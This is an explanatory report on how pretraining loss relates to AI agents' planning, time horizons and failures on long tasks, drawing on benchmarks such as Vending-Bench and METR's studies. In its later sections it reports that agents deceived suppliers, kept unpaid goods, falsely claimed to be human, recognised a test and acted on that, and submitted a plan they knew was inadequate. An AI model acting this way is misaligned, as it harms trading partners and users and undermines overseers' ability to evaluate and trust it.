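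They then trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. For mathematics and programming, the scores are the percentage of problems solved within 16 attempts:

| Benchmark | Next token | Multi-token | Learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (programming) | 65.7 | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 47.8 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 34.2 | 30.9 | 35.1 |
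| GSM8K (school word problems) | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.5 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions, % correct) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 76.6 |

The gains over next-token training are real but modest, and the difference on MATH is within the margin of error. The summary method also used about twice the computing power, because the backward model was as large as the main one. Mahajan and colleagues argue that the extra computation is worthwhile when data is scarcer than computing power, but they didn't test ordinary training with the same amount of computation. If teacher forcing severely damaged planning in real text, removing some of its effect should have helped more than this, at least on problems that need planning. But these benchmarks consist of short problems, so the results are weak evidence about long tasks.

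### Evidence that ordinary predictors look ahead

Next-token training gives models some incentive to prepare for later tokens. When a transformer predicts a token on line 40 of a program, it uses internal results from line 3, so training on the loss at line 40 also adjusts the calculations at line 3. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) measured the effect of this adjustment by training some "myopic" models in which later losses couldn't change earlier calculations. If ordinary models do much better than myopic ones, they must be computing things at line 3 purely for later use. If the two do about equally well, line 40 is reusing results that line 3 needed for its own predictions.

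In an artificial task, models received a random number at each position and usually had to repeat it. Occasionally they had to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten numbers and add the results, which was too much for a small network to compute all at once. The ordinary model learned to compute the function for each number as it arrived, even when the sum was required at only one position in 100 and about 90% of the results were never used. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answered zero.

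A model can learn through training to prepare a result in this way because a single step immediately lowers the loss on a later token. In the star-graph task, the model has to get several steps right before any of them helps.

Wu and colleagues found little preparation of this kind in GPT-2 on real text, but a noticeable amount in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that, in Google's Gemma 2, features learned to help predict later tokens contributed less to predictions up to five tokens ahead than features useful for predicting the next token. Much of what looks like planning may therefore be a by-product of predicting the next token.

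TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes a clearer case of planning, which Anthropic found in 2025 by tracing the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and by the line break the model had already activated the word "rabbit", before writing a second line that led up to it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead, which shows that the activated word influenced what the model wrote. But the plan covered only one line of verse. Claude had also been through post-training, so the experiment can't show that prediction alone taught it to plan.

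Other estimates of how far ahead models plan vary with the task. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to read upcoming tokens from a model's internal state while it reasoned in writing. Beyond the next two tokens, the top five guesses included the right token no more than half the time, except in tasks with a very regular structure. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found short plans when models wrote text from an artificial grammar, but much longer ones when they had to find a path. Models apparently look further ahead when their training rewards it. None of these studies found a plan that spanned thousands of tokens.

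### How special the star graph is

The graph is hard to learn partly because every training example is equally hard. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained models to give only the first step, always with arms of the same length. A small transformer learned this with arms of three nodes but not four, which fits Bachmann and Nagarajan's results, since their shortest arms had four. After finetuning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, reached seven with its reasoning switched off and some examples in the prompt.

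Models that had learned to handle five nodes could then handle up to eight, even though models trained directly on six, seven or eight could only guess. They could apparently carry out longer searches than they could discover through training. Xu and colleagues also cite Saparov and colleagues, whose small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead because their training included easy problems as well as hard ones.

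Real text is more like Saparov's training set. Engineers' logs include migrations of two tables as well as ten, so a model can learn to follow one reference, then two, then more. Total failure is therefore probably a special case. Real tasks are more likely to be affected by the milder problem that Nagarajan and colleagues found, in which a model needs far more examples than it should. This would do the most harm where examples are scarce and all difficult.

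Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that fiction has the same problem. In their example, a hero's friend turns against him and later proves to be a double agent. A model that has already seen the betrayal and the backstory can easily predict the resolution, so it may never learn that the author planned the resolution before writing the betrayal. It would then write arbitrary twists and contrive explanations for them afterwards. They acknowledge that they don't know whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

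Real jobs are also harder than the star graph in one respect, because they involve many decisions. A model that guesses between two arms will soon find the right one if it can try again after a checker rejects its answer. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) instead uses a branching tree, in which every step is a choice. With ten forks and two options at each, a model that guesses reaches the goal once in 1,024 attempts on average.

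### Planning in writing

A model that can write before it answers doesn't have to do the whole search internally. For the graph above, it can write 88, 3, 45, 12 and then give 12 as the first step. Finding each number takes a single look-up from the one before, so the model can now solve the task with the same copying that ruined the original version. When Xu and colleagues trained models to work backwards in writing, the models solved graphs that required looking 20 steps ahead, the longest tried, after only 20 training updates.

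Written reasoning removes the failure on star graphs, but the researchers supplied the method in this experiment. The engineer's log doesn't show how she decided to begin with regions, so training on such logs gives a model few examples of this kind of reasoning. Reinforcement learning can fill some of this gap by rewarding any written reasoning that leads to a correct result. Nagarajan and colleagues doubt that written reasoning is an efficient way to search when there are too many possibilities to list, such as when inventing a riddle or a research idea.

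Loss can therefore understate an agent's ability to plan. When a developer measures loss on finished code, the model has to predict each token without writing notes first. A base model might give "convert regions" a probability of only one third, yet the agent built from it could list the references between the tables, follow them and get the order right.

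## Whether models with equal loss perform equally on long tasks

In figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026, several models with almost identical losses differ widely in their results as agents. This suggests that loss doesn't capture everything that matters on a long task.

### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's 13 models begin with GPT-3.5, which had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's held-out code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that produced major mathematical results. The corresponding perplexities are 2.69, 2.48 and 2.14. These differences are per token, so they compound over longer text. Over a typical stretch of 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the actual code a probability about three million (e¹⁵) times as high as a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

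Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the curve. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the first rate and less than one at the second. The ratio between the two rates depends on how one fits the trend. A Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times faster.

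Models with similar loss can differ in capability. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, and that loss began to fall again only with GPT-5.3. Yet GPT-5.2 is clearly more capable than GPT-4.

Part of that flat stretch may come from the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a piece of code into 1,000 tokens and the new one cuts it into 950. GPT-4's loss of 0.910 nats per old token would then be 0.958 per new token, and GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be an improvement of 0.054 instead of the published 0.006. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the years before 2026 look flatter than they were, and the acceleration looks sharper. The change can't explain the fall in 2026, which came long after it.

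OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of held-out code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this. Every model predicted the same code, so an unusually easy sample would lower all the losses together, but a small sample can still obscure differences of a few thousandths. Ord also objects that recent models train on more code than older ones. Doubling the share of code in a model's training data would probably lower its loss on code, even if the model became no better at anything else.

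Another objection accepts the numbers but disputes that the trend will continue. *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread from 2026, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and, once it solved the problem, put two years of accumulated research and unused computing power into a few models within about six months. If so, the steep trend reflects a backlog and may soon flatten. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent rate, OpenAI would get from its best published loss, 0.732, to 0.70 in about two and a half months, but it would take longer if the trend flattens.

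### Equal losses and unequal time horizons

Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. As the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the index uses item response theory, a method for placing test-takers and questions on the same scale. In a common form of the method, which Epoch AI used for a similar index of mathematics, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

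P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When θ equals b, the chance is one half. Because easy and hard questions share a scale, the method can compare models that took different tests. On the index's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so 20 points is the distance between those two.

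The index measures general capability, so the table below also gives METR's original estimates of the models' time horizons, rounded. The losses and scores come from Anthropic's charts, as reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the usual name for an update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Loss of its base model | Capability index | 50% time horizon |
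|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 9 minutes |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 39 minutes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 1.5 hours |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 18 minutes |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 28 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 54 minutes |

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) notes that only the slopes of the two companies' loss curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code. The table therefore doesn't show that Claude's losses are three times better than OpenAI's. Within each company, it does show that models with almost the same loss can perform very differently on long tasks. o3's time horizon is ten times GPT-4o's, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's is three times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

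The Direct Approach's rule that coherent length is inversely proportional to excess loss predicts almost no difference between GPT-4o and o3. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code, but it can't be above 0.732, because one of the company's models has reached that. Even with the floor at 0.732, the rule gives

length for o3 / length for GPT-4o = (0.904 − 0.732)/(0.902 − 0.732) = 1.012

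which is an increase of 1.2%. The rule describes text from base models and measures length in tokens, so a tenfold rise in human working time doesn't refute it. It does show that later training can change an agent's range by far more than the rule could predict from loss.

The pattern also holds over a longer period. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, loss fell by 0.08 and the time horizon grew roughly eightfold, from 36 seconds to about five minutes. Loss then hardly changed until GPT-5.2. Yet CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* reports a time horizon of over two hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out shortly before GPT-5.2. That is more than twenty times GPT-4's horizon.

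### How far to trust the horizons

Doubling a model's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyses METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian instead estimated the relation from the data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the rise from GPT-4o's 9 minutes to o1's 39 falls within that range, so the fourfold increase exaggerates how much better o1 is. The rise from o1 to o3 is entirely above that range.

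The estimates of how long tasks take people are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But these errors affect all the models similarly, which is why the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The ratio between GPT-4o's horizon and o3's should be similarly robust, even if neither figure is exactly right.

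In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. METR (2026) reports that the new horizons generally fell within the old margins of error. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the current estimates and the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. The 80% figure is more useful to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

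Time horizons are harder to estimate for the newest models because METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Evidence on the effects of the sharp fall in loss in 2026 therefore has to come mainly from capability indices.

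### What a lower loss adds

Equal-loss comparisons show that later training matters, but they can't show whether loss does, because loss doesn't vary in them. Testing that requires models with different losses and similar later training. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 come close, since neither had the large-scale reinforcement learning that went into o1 and o3. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, which was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and scored 137, which was 10 points higher.

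Lower loss therefore does seem to make models more capable, but not at a fixed rate:

| Comparison | Change in loss | Change in index | Points per 0.01 of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | −0.028 | +10 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o to o3 | −0.002 | +22 | 110 |
| o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra | −0.141 | +27.4 | 1.9 |

The second row almost entirely reflects later training. The third combines a very large fall in loss with a year and a half of other improvements, yet its gain per unit of loss is only about half that of the first. At GPT-4.5's rate, the fall in loss alone would have raised the score of o3's successor from 149 to about 199, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. The lower rate may mean that further improvements in predicting OpenAI's code are less useful for other tasks. GPT-4.5 is also newer than GPT-4o, so some of its ten points may come from better post-training, which would make the first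 row's rate too high.

Anthropic's models from 2026 look more favourable to loss. These are the figures that 机器之心 gives for four released models and three that Anthropic has kept internal:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
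| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The correlation between loss and score is −0.95, and ranking these models by loss before post-training would have put only one neighbouring pair in the wrong order. However, most of the models with lower losses are also newer, so they probably had better post-training too. The Sonnet models had no such correlation because Anthropic improved their post-training while their loss stayed the same.

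Two pairs in the table help separate the effect of loss from the effect of other differences between models. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 went into post-training in the same batch, so their later training was probably similar. Fable 5.2 had a loss 0.006 lower and scored 2 points higher. The August internal model and Fable 5.2 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 3.6 points. So even while loss was falling quickly, score differences unrelated to loss were at least as large as those that accompanied a visible drop in loss. One pair of each kind isn't enough to estimate how large either effect generally is.

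Small differences in loss between companies, or between very different training methods, are even harder to interpret. Kaplan thinks several changes could worsen a developer's loss without weakening its finished models, including lowering the learning rate differently near the end of pretraining, adding other training objectives, and letting the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. These changes can also happen for ordinary engineering reasons, so a model with a slightly higher loss isn't necessarily a worse starting point for an agent.

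Kaplan thinks loss reflects a model's strength much better than the amount of training computation does. Algorithms have improved so quickly that, according to Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A limit based on computation could therefore miss the strongest models, while measuring their loss would at least show that they had become better at prediction.

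### The acceleration that capability indices don't show

OpenAI's loss fell sharply from early 2026, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break in the trend at that point, according to Techkoll's account of a METR research note from December 2026. If loss determined capability, capability should have accelerated when the loss fell.

How surprising the missing break is depends on how much lower loss had been contributing to the scores. Suppose that OpenAI's scores had been rising by 15 points a year, with 2 points from lower loss and 13 from everything else. If loss then fell seven times as fast and the rest stayed the same, scores would rise by 27 points a year, which would be hard to miss. If lower loss had contributed only half a point, the yearly gain would increase from 15 points to 18, and nine months of noisy scores might not reveal the change. Lower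 loss could therefore be useful without producing a visible break, as long as it had contributed little during the flat years. Progress in later training may also have slowed just as prediction began improving faster.

In its note, METR offers another explanation as a hypothesis. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as long written reasoning, and improvements in that ability can raise benchmark scores even if loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models have relied on the two abilities in different proportions over time. Both indices reflect improvements in either ability because they let models write as much as they need. METR says its notes receive less review than its full reports.

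The hypothesis fits the equal-loss comparisons well. o1 and o3 have almost the same loss as GPT-4o but make much better use of long reasoning. Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity, so such reasoning can improve greatly without affecting the curve. However, OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without written reasoning. A test that required an immediate answer might therefore have shown a sharper acceleration in 2026 than the indices do.

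Earlier accelerations are easier to link to reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted later results on four measures of progress. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, was the best fit for the general index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

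The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results to compare with. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also cautions that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy to apply.

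The companies also sped up at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, separates the index scores by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later, caused both jumps. The coding agents of 2024 were too weak to explain the first jump, although many people attribute the later one to agents helping with AI development.

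OpenAI's scores jumped too early for lower loss to explain the change. Anthropic's jump is harder to interpret, because its scores began rising faster only a few months before its loss began falling faster. According to Techkoll, METR finds the 2026 change in Anthropic's loss less distinct than the change in OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years.

### Ivanov's regression

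Comparing selected pairs leaves room for cherry-picking. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), used every open-weight reasoning model that had a published base model and an index score, except one that was too large for his machine. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so he could measure the losses himself. His 19 models had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026.

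Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text published after the model's training data ended, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a formula of this form:

index score = constant + b × loss of the base model + c × release date

The constant and the weights b and c are the values that best fit the formula to the 19 scores. With the date in years, c is 6.9 (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). If two base models have the same loss but one of the finished models was released a year later, the formula predicts that the later one will score 6.9 points higher.

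Loss and release date together account for 90% of the variation in scores (R squared = 0.90), but this doesn't show how well loss alone would predict them. The models also vary greatly in size, and predicting the difference between a small model and a very large one is easier than ranking the best models of several companies.

To put the 6.9 points in context, Ivanov estimated how fast the best open-weight reasoning models were improving overall, and got 13.3 points a year. Dividing one by the other gives

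6.9/13.3 = 52%

with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Roughly speaking, about half of the progress would have happened even if base models had stopped getting better at prediction, and the other 6.4 points a year came with lower loss. For a cap on loss, Ivanov draws the conclusion that it could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. He considers that far from certain, especially because a cap would push developers to put more effort into everything else.

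Ivanov's results also address Ord's objection about code. He repeated the analysis with losses on web pages, on code and on a miscellaneous collection of text, and the headline figure barely changed. Losses on the three collections correlated strongly, so an open-weight model with a low loss on code usually has a low loss on other text too. Restricting the analysis to one developer's models changed the estimate more, but the results were still compatible with 52%.

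### What the release date stands for

The 52% may not all come from post-training, because the release date in Ivanov's formula stands in for everything that improved over those 18 months other than average loss. That includes reinforcement learning and better demonstrations, but also improvements to base models that hardly affect average loss, such as a little mid-training on text that shows errors and their repair.

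Errors in measuring the quality of base models would have a similar effect. Suppose only the base model's quality mattered, and loss measured it imperfectly. Because newer base models are usually better, the release date would help predict the quality that loss had missed. The regression would then give the date a positive weight even if later training had contributed nothing.

Other biases work in the opposite direction. A developer with more money and skilled researchers is likely to have both a lower loss and better reinforcement learning, so the formula may attribute to loss some of the gains from reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning works better on stronger base models, the two contributions multiply, and a formula that only adds them can't represent this. Nineteen models are too few to resolve all these possibilities, so the 52% is best read as a description of how scores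 have moved in this group.

The estimate also leaves out the largest known effect of later training, the jump from ordinary models to reasoning models, because Ivanov included only reasoning models. OpenAI's models gained 22 points in about eleven months between GPT-4o and o3, at almost constant loss, which is more than three times Ivanov's annual figure. Claude gained 10.5 points in about eight months between versions 3.5 and 3.7, which is more than twice his figure. Another jump of that size would make his estimate much too low.

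### Whether agency is a separate ability

The equal-loss comparisons might suggest that training on prediction gives a model knowledge and later training adds a separate ability to act. If so, question-answering tests should be poor predictors of how well a model performs as an agent.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of predicting agents' scores. Some predicted scores directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of capability, then used it to predict the agent's score. One such measure was the first principal component of several benchmarks, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. Another was the Elo rating, which is based on people's comparisons of two models' answers. The researchers tested the methods by forecasting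 results that were already known, and used the Elo method for their main forecasts. They warned that these forecasts might be too low because they didn't account for models using more computation while working on a task.

If general measures predict agents' scores, agency and general ability can't be entirely unrelated, but this is weaker evidence of a connection than it seems, because almost everything about language models has improved over time. Similarly, children's height predicts their vocabulary quite well because both increase with age, even though growing taller doesn't teach children words. A better test is to change one ability and see whether the other changes too.

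Later training comes close to such a test, because it changes the model while leaving the base model's loss the same. For the six models with equal losses in the table above, the correlation between the general index and the logarithm of the time horizon is 0.95, and the two measures rank only one pair differently, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Six models from two companies are a small sample, and the measures aren't fully independent, because some of the index's benchmarks also require models to act as agents. Still, if later training had mostly added a separate skill of acting as an agent, horizons should have risen much more than the index would suggest.

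METR's hypothesis suggests that it is more useful to distinguish what a model can do in a few tokens from how much more it achieves when it can write, use tools and check the results. The second ability helps with both competition math problems and database migrations. This would explain why general scores and time horizons rose together at constant loss, and why progress on WeirdML, which allows few attempts and no external tools, didn't speed up with them.

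A general capability score is therefore a better guide than loss to how long a task an agent can complete. But a developer can only get that score after further training, whereas loss is available as soon as pretraining ends. For this reason, Kaplan accepts loss as an early warning and wants developers to combine it with tests of the finished model.

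## How agents fail on long tasks and which failures lower loss would cure

Current agents often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. In March, METR (2026) put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and companies have released stronger models since. But agents still fail more often on long tasks than on short ones, and neither a capability score nor a pass rate shows why. In the engineer's database migration, for example, an agent could fail in at least five ways:

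| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| A wrong step | The agent puts the wrong column name in a command |
| Lost or misread context | It changes a table that the engineer told it to leave alone |
| A poor plan | It deletes the old records before converting them |
| An unnoticed error | The backup fails, and the agent carries on as if it had worked |
| Drift from the goal | It starts redesigning the company's reports and never finishes the migration |

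One failure often has several of these causes. Lower loss should help with some of them much more than with others.

### A simulated year in business

METR (2026) warns that a time horizon isn't how long an AI can work independently. Vending-Bench, a test from Andon Labs, comes closer to measuring that. An agent runs a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each job is simple, but a full run takes more than 20 million tokens.

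*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but that every model had some runs that collapsed. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot their own orders, or fell into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. On the Latent Space podcast, Andon Labs' founders described one such case in which Claude tried to call the FBI over a $2 daily charge.

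A larger context would probably not have prevented the failures. Although 20 million tokens are far more than a model can read at once, Petersson found no clear correlation between when the model's context filled up and when it failed. The loops look more like the result of models' tendency to continue whatever their own log contains, so that after an agent writes one panicked email, the most likely next email is also panicked.

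The current version of the test is harder. According to Epoch AI, it adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The agent starts with $500, and its score is its bank balance after a simulated year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these averages for September, rounded to the nearest $100:

| Model | Balance after one year |
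|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

The best models now seem to get through the year without collapsing. On the leaderboard for Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra's average over five runs has a margin of $1,074. That margin would have been at least three times as wide if even one run had ended with only the original $500.

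These results can't show whether better prediction or later training prevented the collapses, because the newer models have had more of both. Anthropic also had Claude run a real shop. In the first phase, Claude lost money, sold tungsten cubes below cost and claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic changed both the model and its instructions for the second phase, so any difference between the phases is no easier to interpret.

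Among the newest models, lower loss doesn't reliably bring a higher balance on Vending-Bench 2. Claude Fable 5.2 has the lowest loss and the highest capability score of the released models in Anthropic's charts, but it ranked only 12th on the benchmark in November. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt and mistook customer complaints for exam questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

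Fable 5.2 kept track of what it was doing, so its failure was different in kind from the meltdowns of 2025. Better prediction might not cure it and could make it worse, because a better predictor is more likely to recognise a test it has read about.

A high balance doesn't guarantee good conduct either. Andon Labs found that all three models it tested in September deceived their suppliers, and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. An agent can keep pursuing profit for a whole year while ignoring limits its owner would have taken for granted.

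Andon Labs has since moved from simulation to real companies with its *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, without making a sale. Most people would also lose money in the first 77 hours of a new business, so the losses are weak evidence about coherence. GPT-6.2 Astra's first place does show that ranking agents by profit can reward one for doing almost nothing.

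### Lengthening tasks in controlled steps

A year in business is long, complicated and unpredictable, so it's hard to tell which of these makes an agent fail. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to vary length on its own. They defined a task's length as the fewest useful actions that could complete it. Buying wireless headphones for under $200 has a length of eight, even if an agent clicks 50 times. They then lengthened simple tasks by inserting required steps or by joining several tasks into one.

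They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and a pair of simulated robot arms. Success dropped sharply in all four settings, though at different lengths. With the robot arms, the success rates were:

| Task length | GPT-5-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 93% | 96% |
| Second | 41% | 26% |
| Third | 26% | 11% |
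| Longest | 7% | 4% |

Wang and colleagues attribute such drops to small errors that compound from step to step, but independent errors alone cannot explain these numbers. If a long task were just several copies of the shortest one, it would take about 34 copies for GPT-5-mini's success rate to fall to 7% and about 87 for Claude's to fall to 4%, but the simulation contained only three cubes.

Most of the difficulty must therefore have come from fitting the steps together. In one failed plan, the arm picked up a cube, moved to the next one and tried to grasp it without putting the first one down. Each movement would have been fine in a shorter task. The agents also had to write the whole plan in advance and got no feedback while the simulator ran it. They had no chance to recover from mistakes, which is harsher than most agents' working conditions.

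To find out why runs failed, Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven categories:

| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Environment | The surroundings change, or the agent doesn't notice that they have |
| Instruction | The instruction is unclear, or the agent misses part of it |
| Planning error | The agent picks the wrong steps or the wrong order |
| History error accumulation | Later steps build on an early mistake |
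| Memory limitation | Information has dropped out of the model's context |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The information is still in the context, but the agent ignores it |
| False assumption | The agent relies on something it hasn't checked |

The first four categories made up 72.5% of the failures and the last three 27.5%. A language model assigned the categories, and its labels closely matched a human expert's on 40 test cases. Two human experts agreed with each other somewhat less, so the exact shares are uncertain.

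Whether lower loss would help depends on whether the failure is a memory limitation or catastrophic forgetting. If a user says "never touch the payments tables" and the software later cuts that line to save space, the failure is a memory limitation, and better prediction can't bring the line back. The software has to keep the line or store it somewhere the agent will look. If the line is still there and the agent ignores it, the failure is catastrophic forgetting, and lower loss might help, provided that the improvement came from better use of distant text.

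Several of the published failures show sudden drift. One agent was counting the errors in a set of log files, noticed an extra line in its output, and began counting the files in an unrelated system folder. Another gave the number of files in that folder as its final answer to a question about adding up integers.

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger base models alone are unlikely to cure the main failures, especially those in planning. They may be right, but their experiment can't establish this because they tested only two models, both from 2025, and couldn't vary the quality of prediction while keeping everything else the same. A stronger argument for their conclusion is that finished text contains little planning.

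Later training doesn't guarantee good planning habits. METR (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, discovered at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. METR suspects that the model has a strong drive to tick items off a list and avoids unticking them. In another task, the model used most of its limited queries in an automatic script that didn't print the results.

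Newer models can complete much longer tasks, at least in programming. Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) tests agents on building web applications from scratch, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 84% in December, taking about 41 minutes per application. Finishing every part of a task is harder. In the November results of Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 fully solved 40% of 30 Android programming tasks, but its runs averaged 81% of the way to a solution. If solved tasks count as 100%, the failed runs had done about two thirds of the work on average.

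### The half-life of an agent

A simple formula links an agent's success rate to the length of its tasks. Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed in May 2025 that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. If h is its 50% time horizon, it completes a task of length t with probability

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive element. An agent with an 8-hour horizon completes half of all 8-hour tasks, a quarter of 16-hour tasks and an eighth of 24-hour tasks. Turning the formula around gives the length of task that the agent completes with any chosen probability p:

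t = h × ln p / ln 0.5

For a success rate of 80%, t is 8 × 0.322, or 2.6 hours. For 99%, t is 8 × 0.0145 = 0.116 hours, so an agent that completes 8-hour tasks half the time is 99% reliable only on tasks of about 7 minutes or less.

This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. Ord found that it fitted METR's results about as well as the curve METR used. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

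As with LeCun's formula, only unrepaired errors count. Suppose an agent makes one serious error per hour of human work and repairs 90% of them. Its unrepaired errors come at a rate of 0.1 per hour, so its half-life is

ln 2 / 0.1 = 6.9 hours

Making half as many errors would double the half-life to 13.9 hours, and so would repairing 95% of them. Lower loss should help mainly by preventing errors, because a model that gives more probability to the right command will choose it more often. Two agents with the same loss but different repair rates could therefore have very different half-lives.

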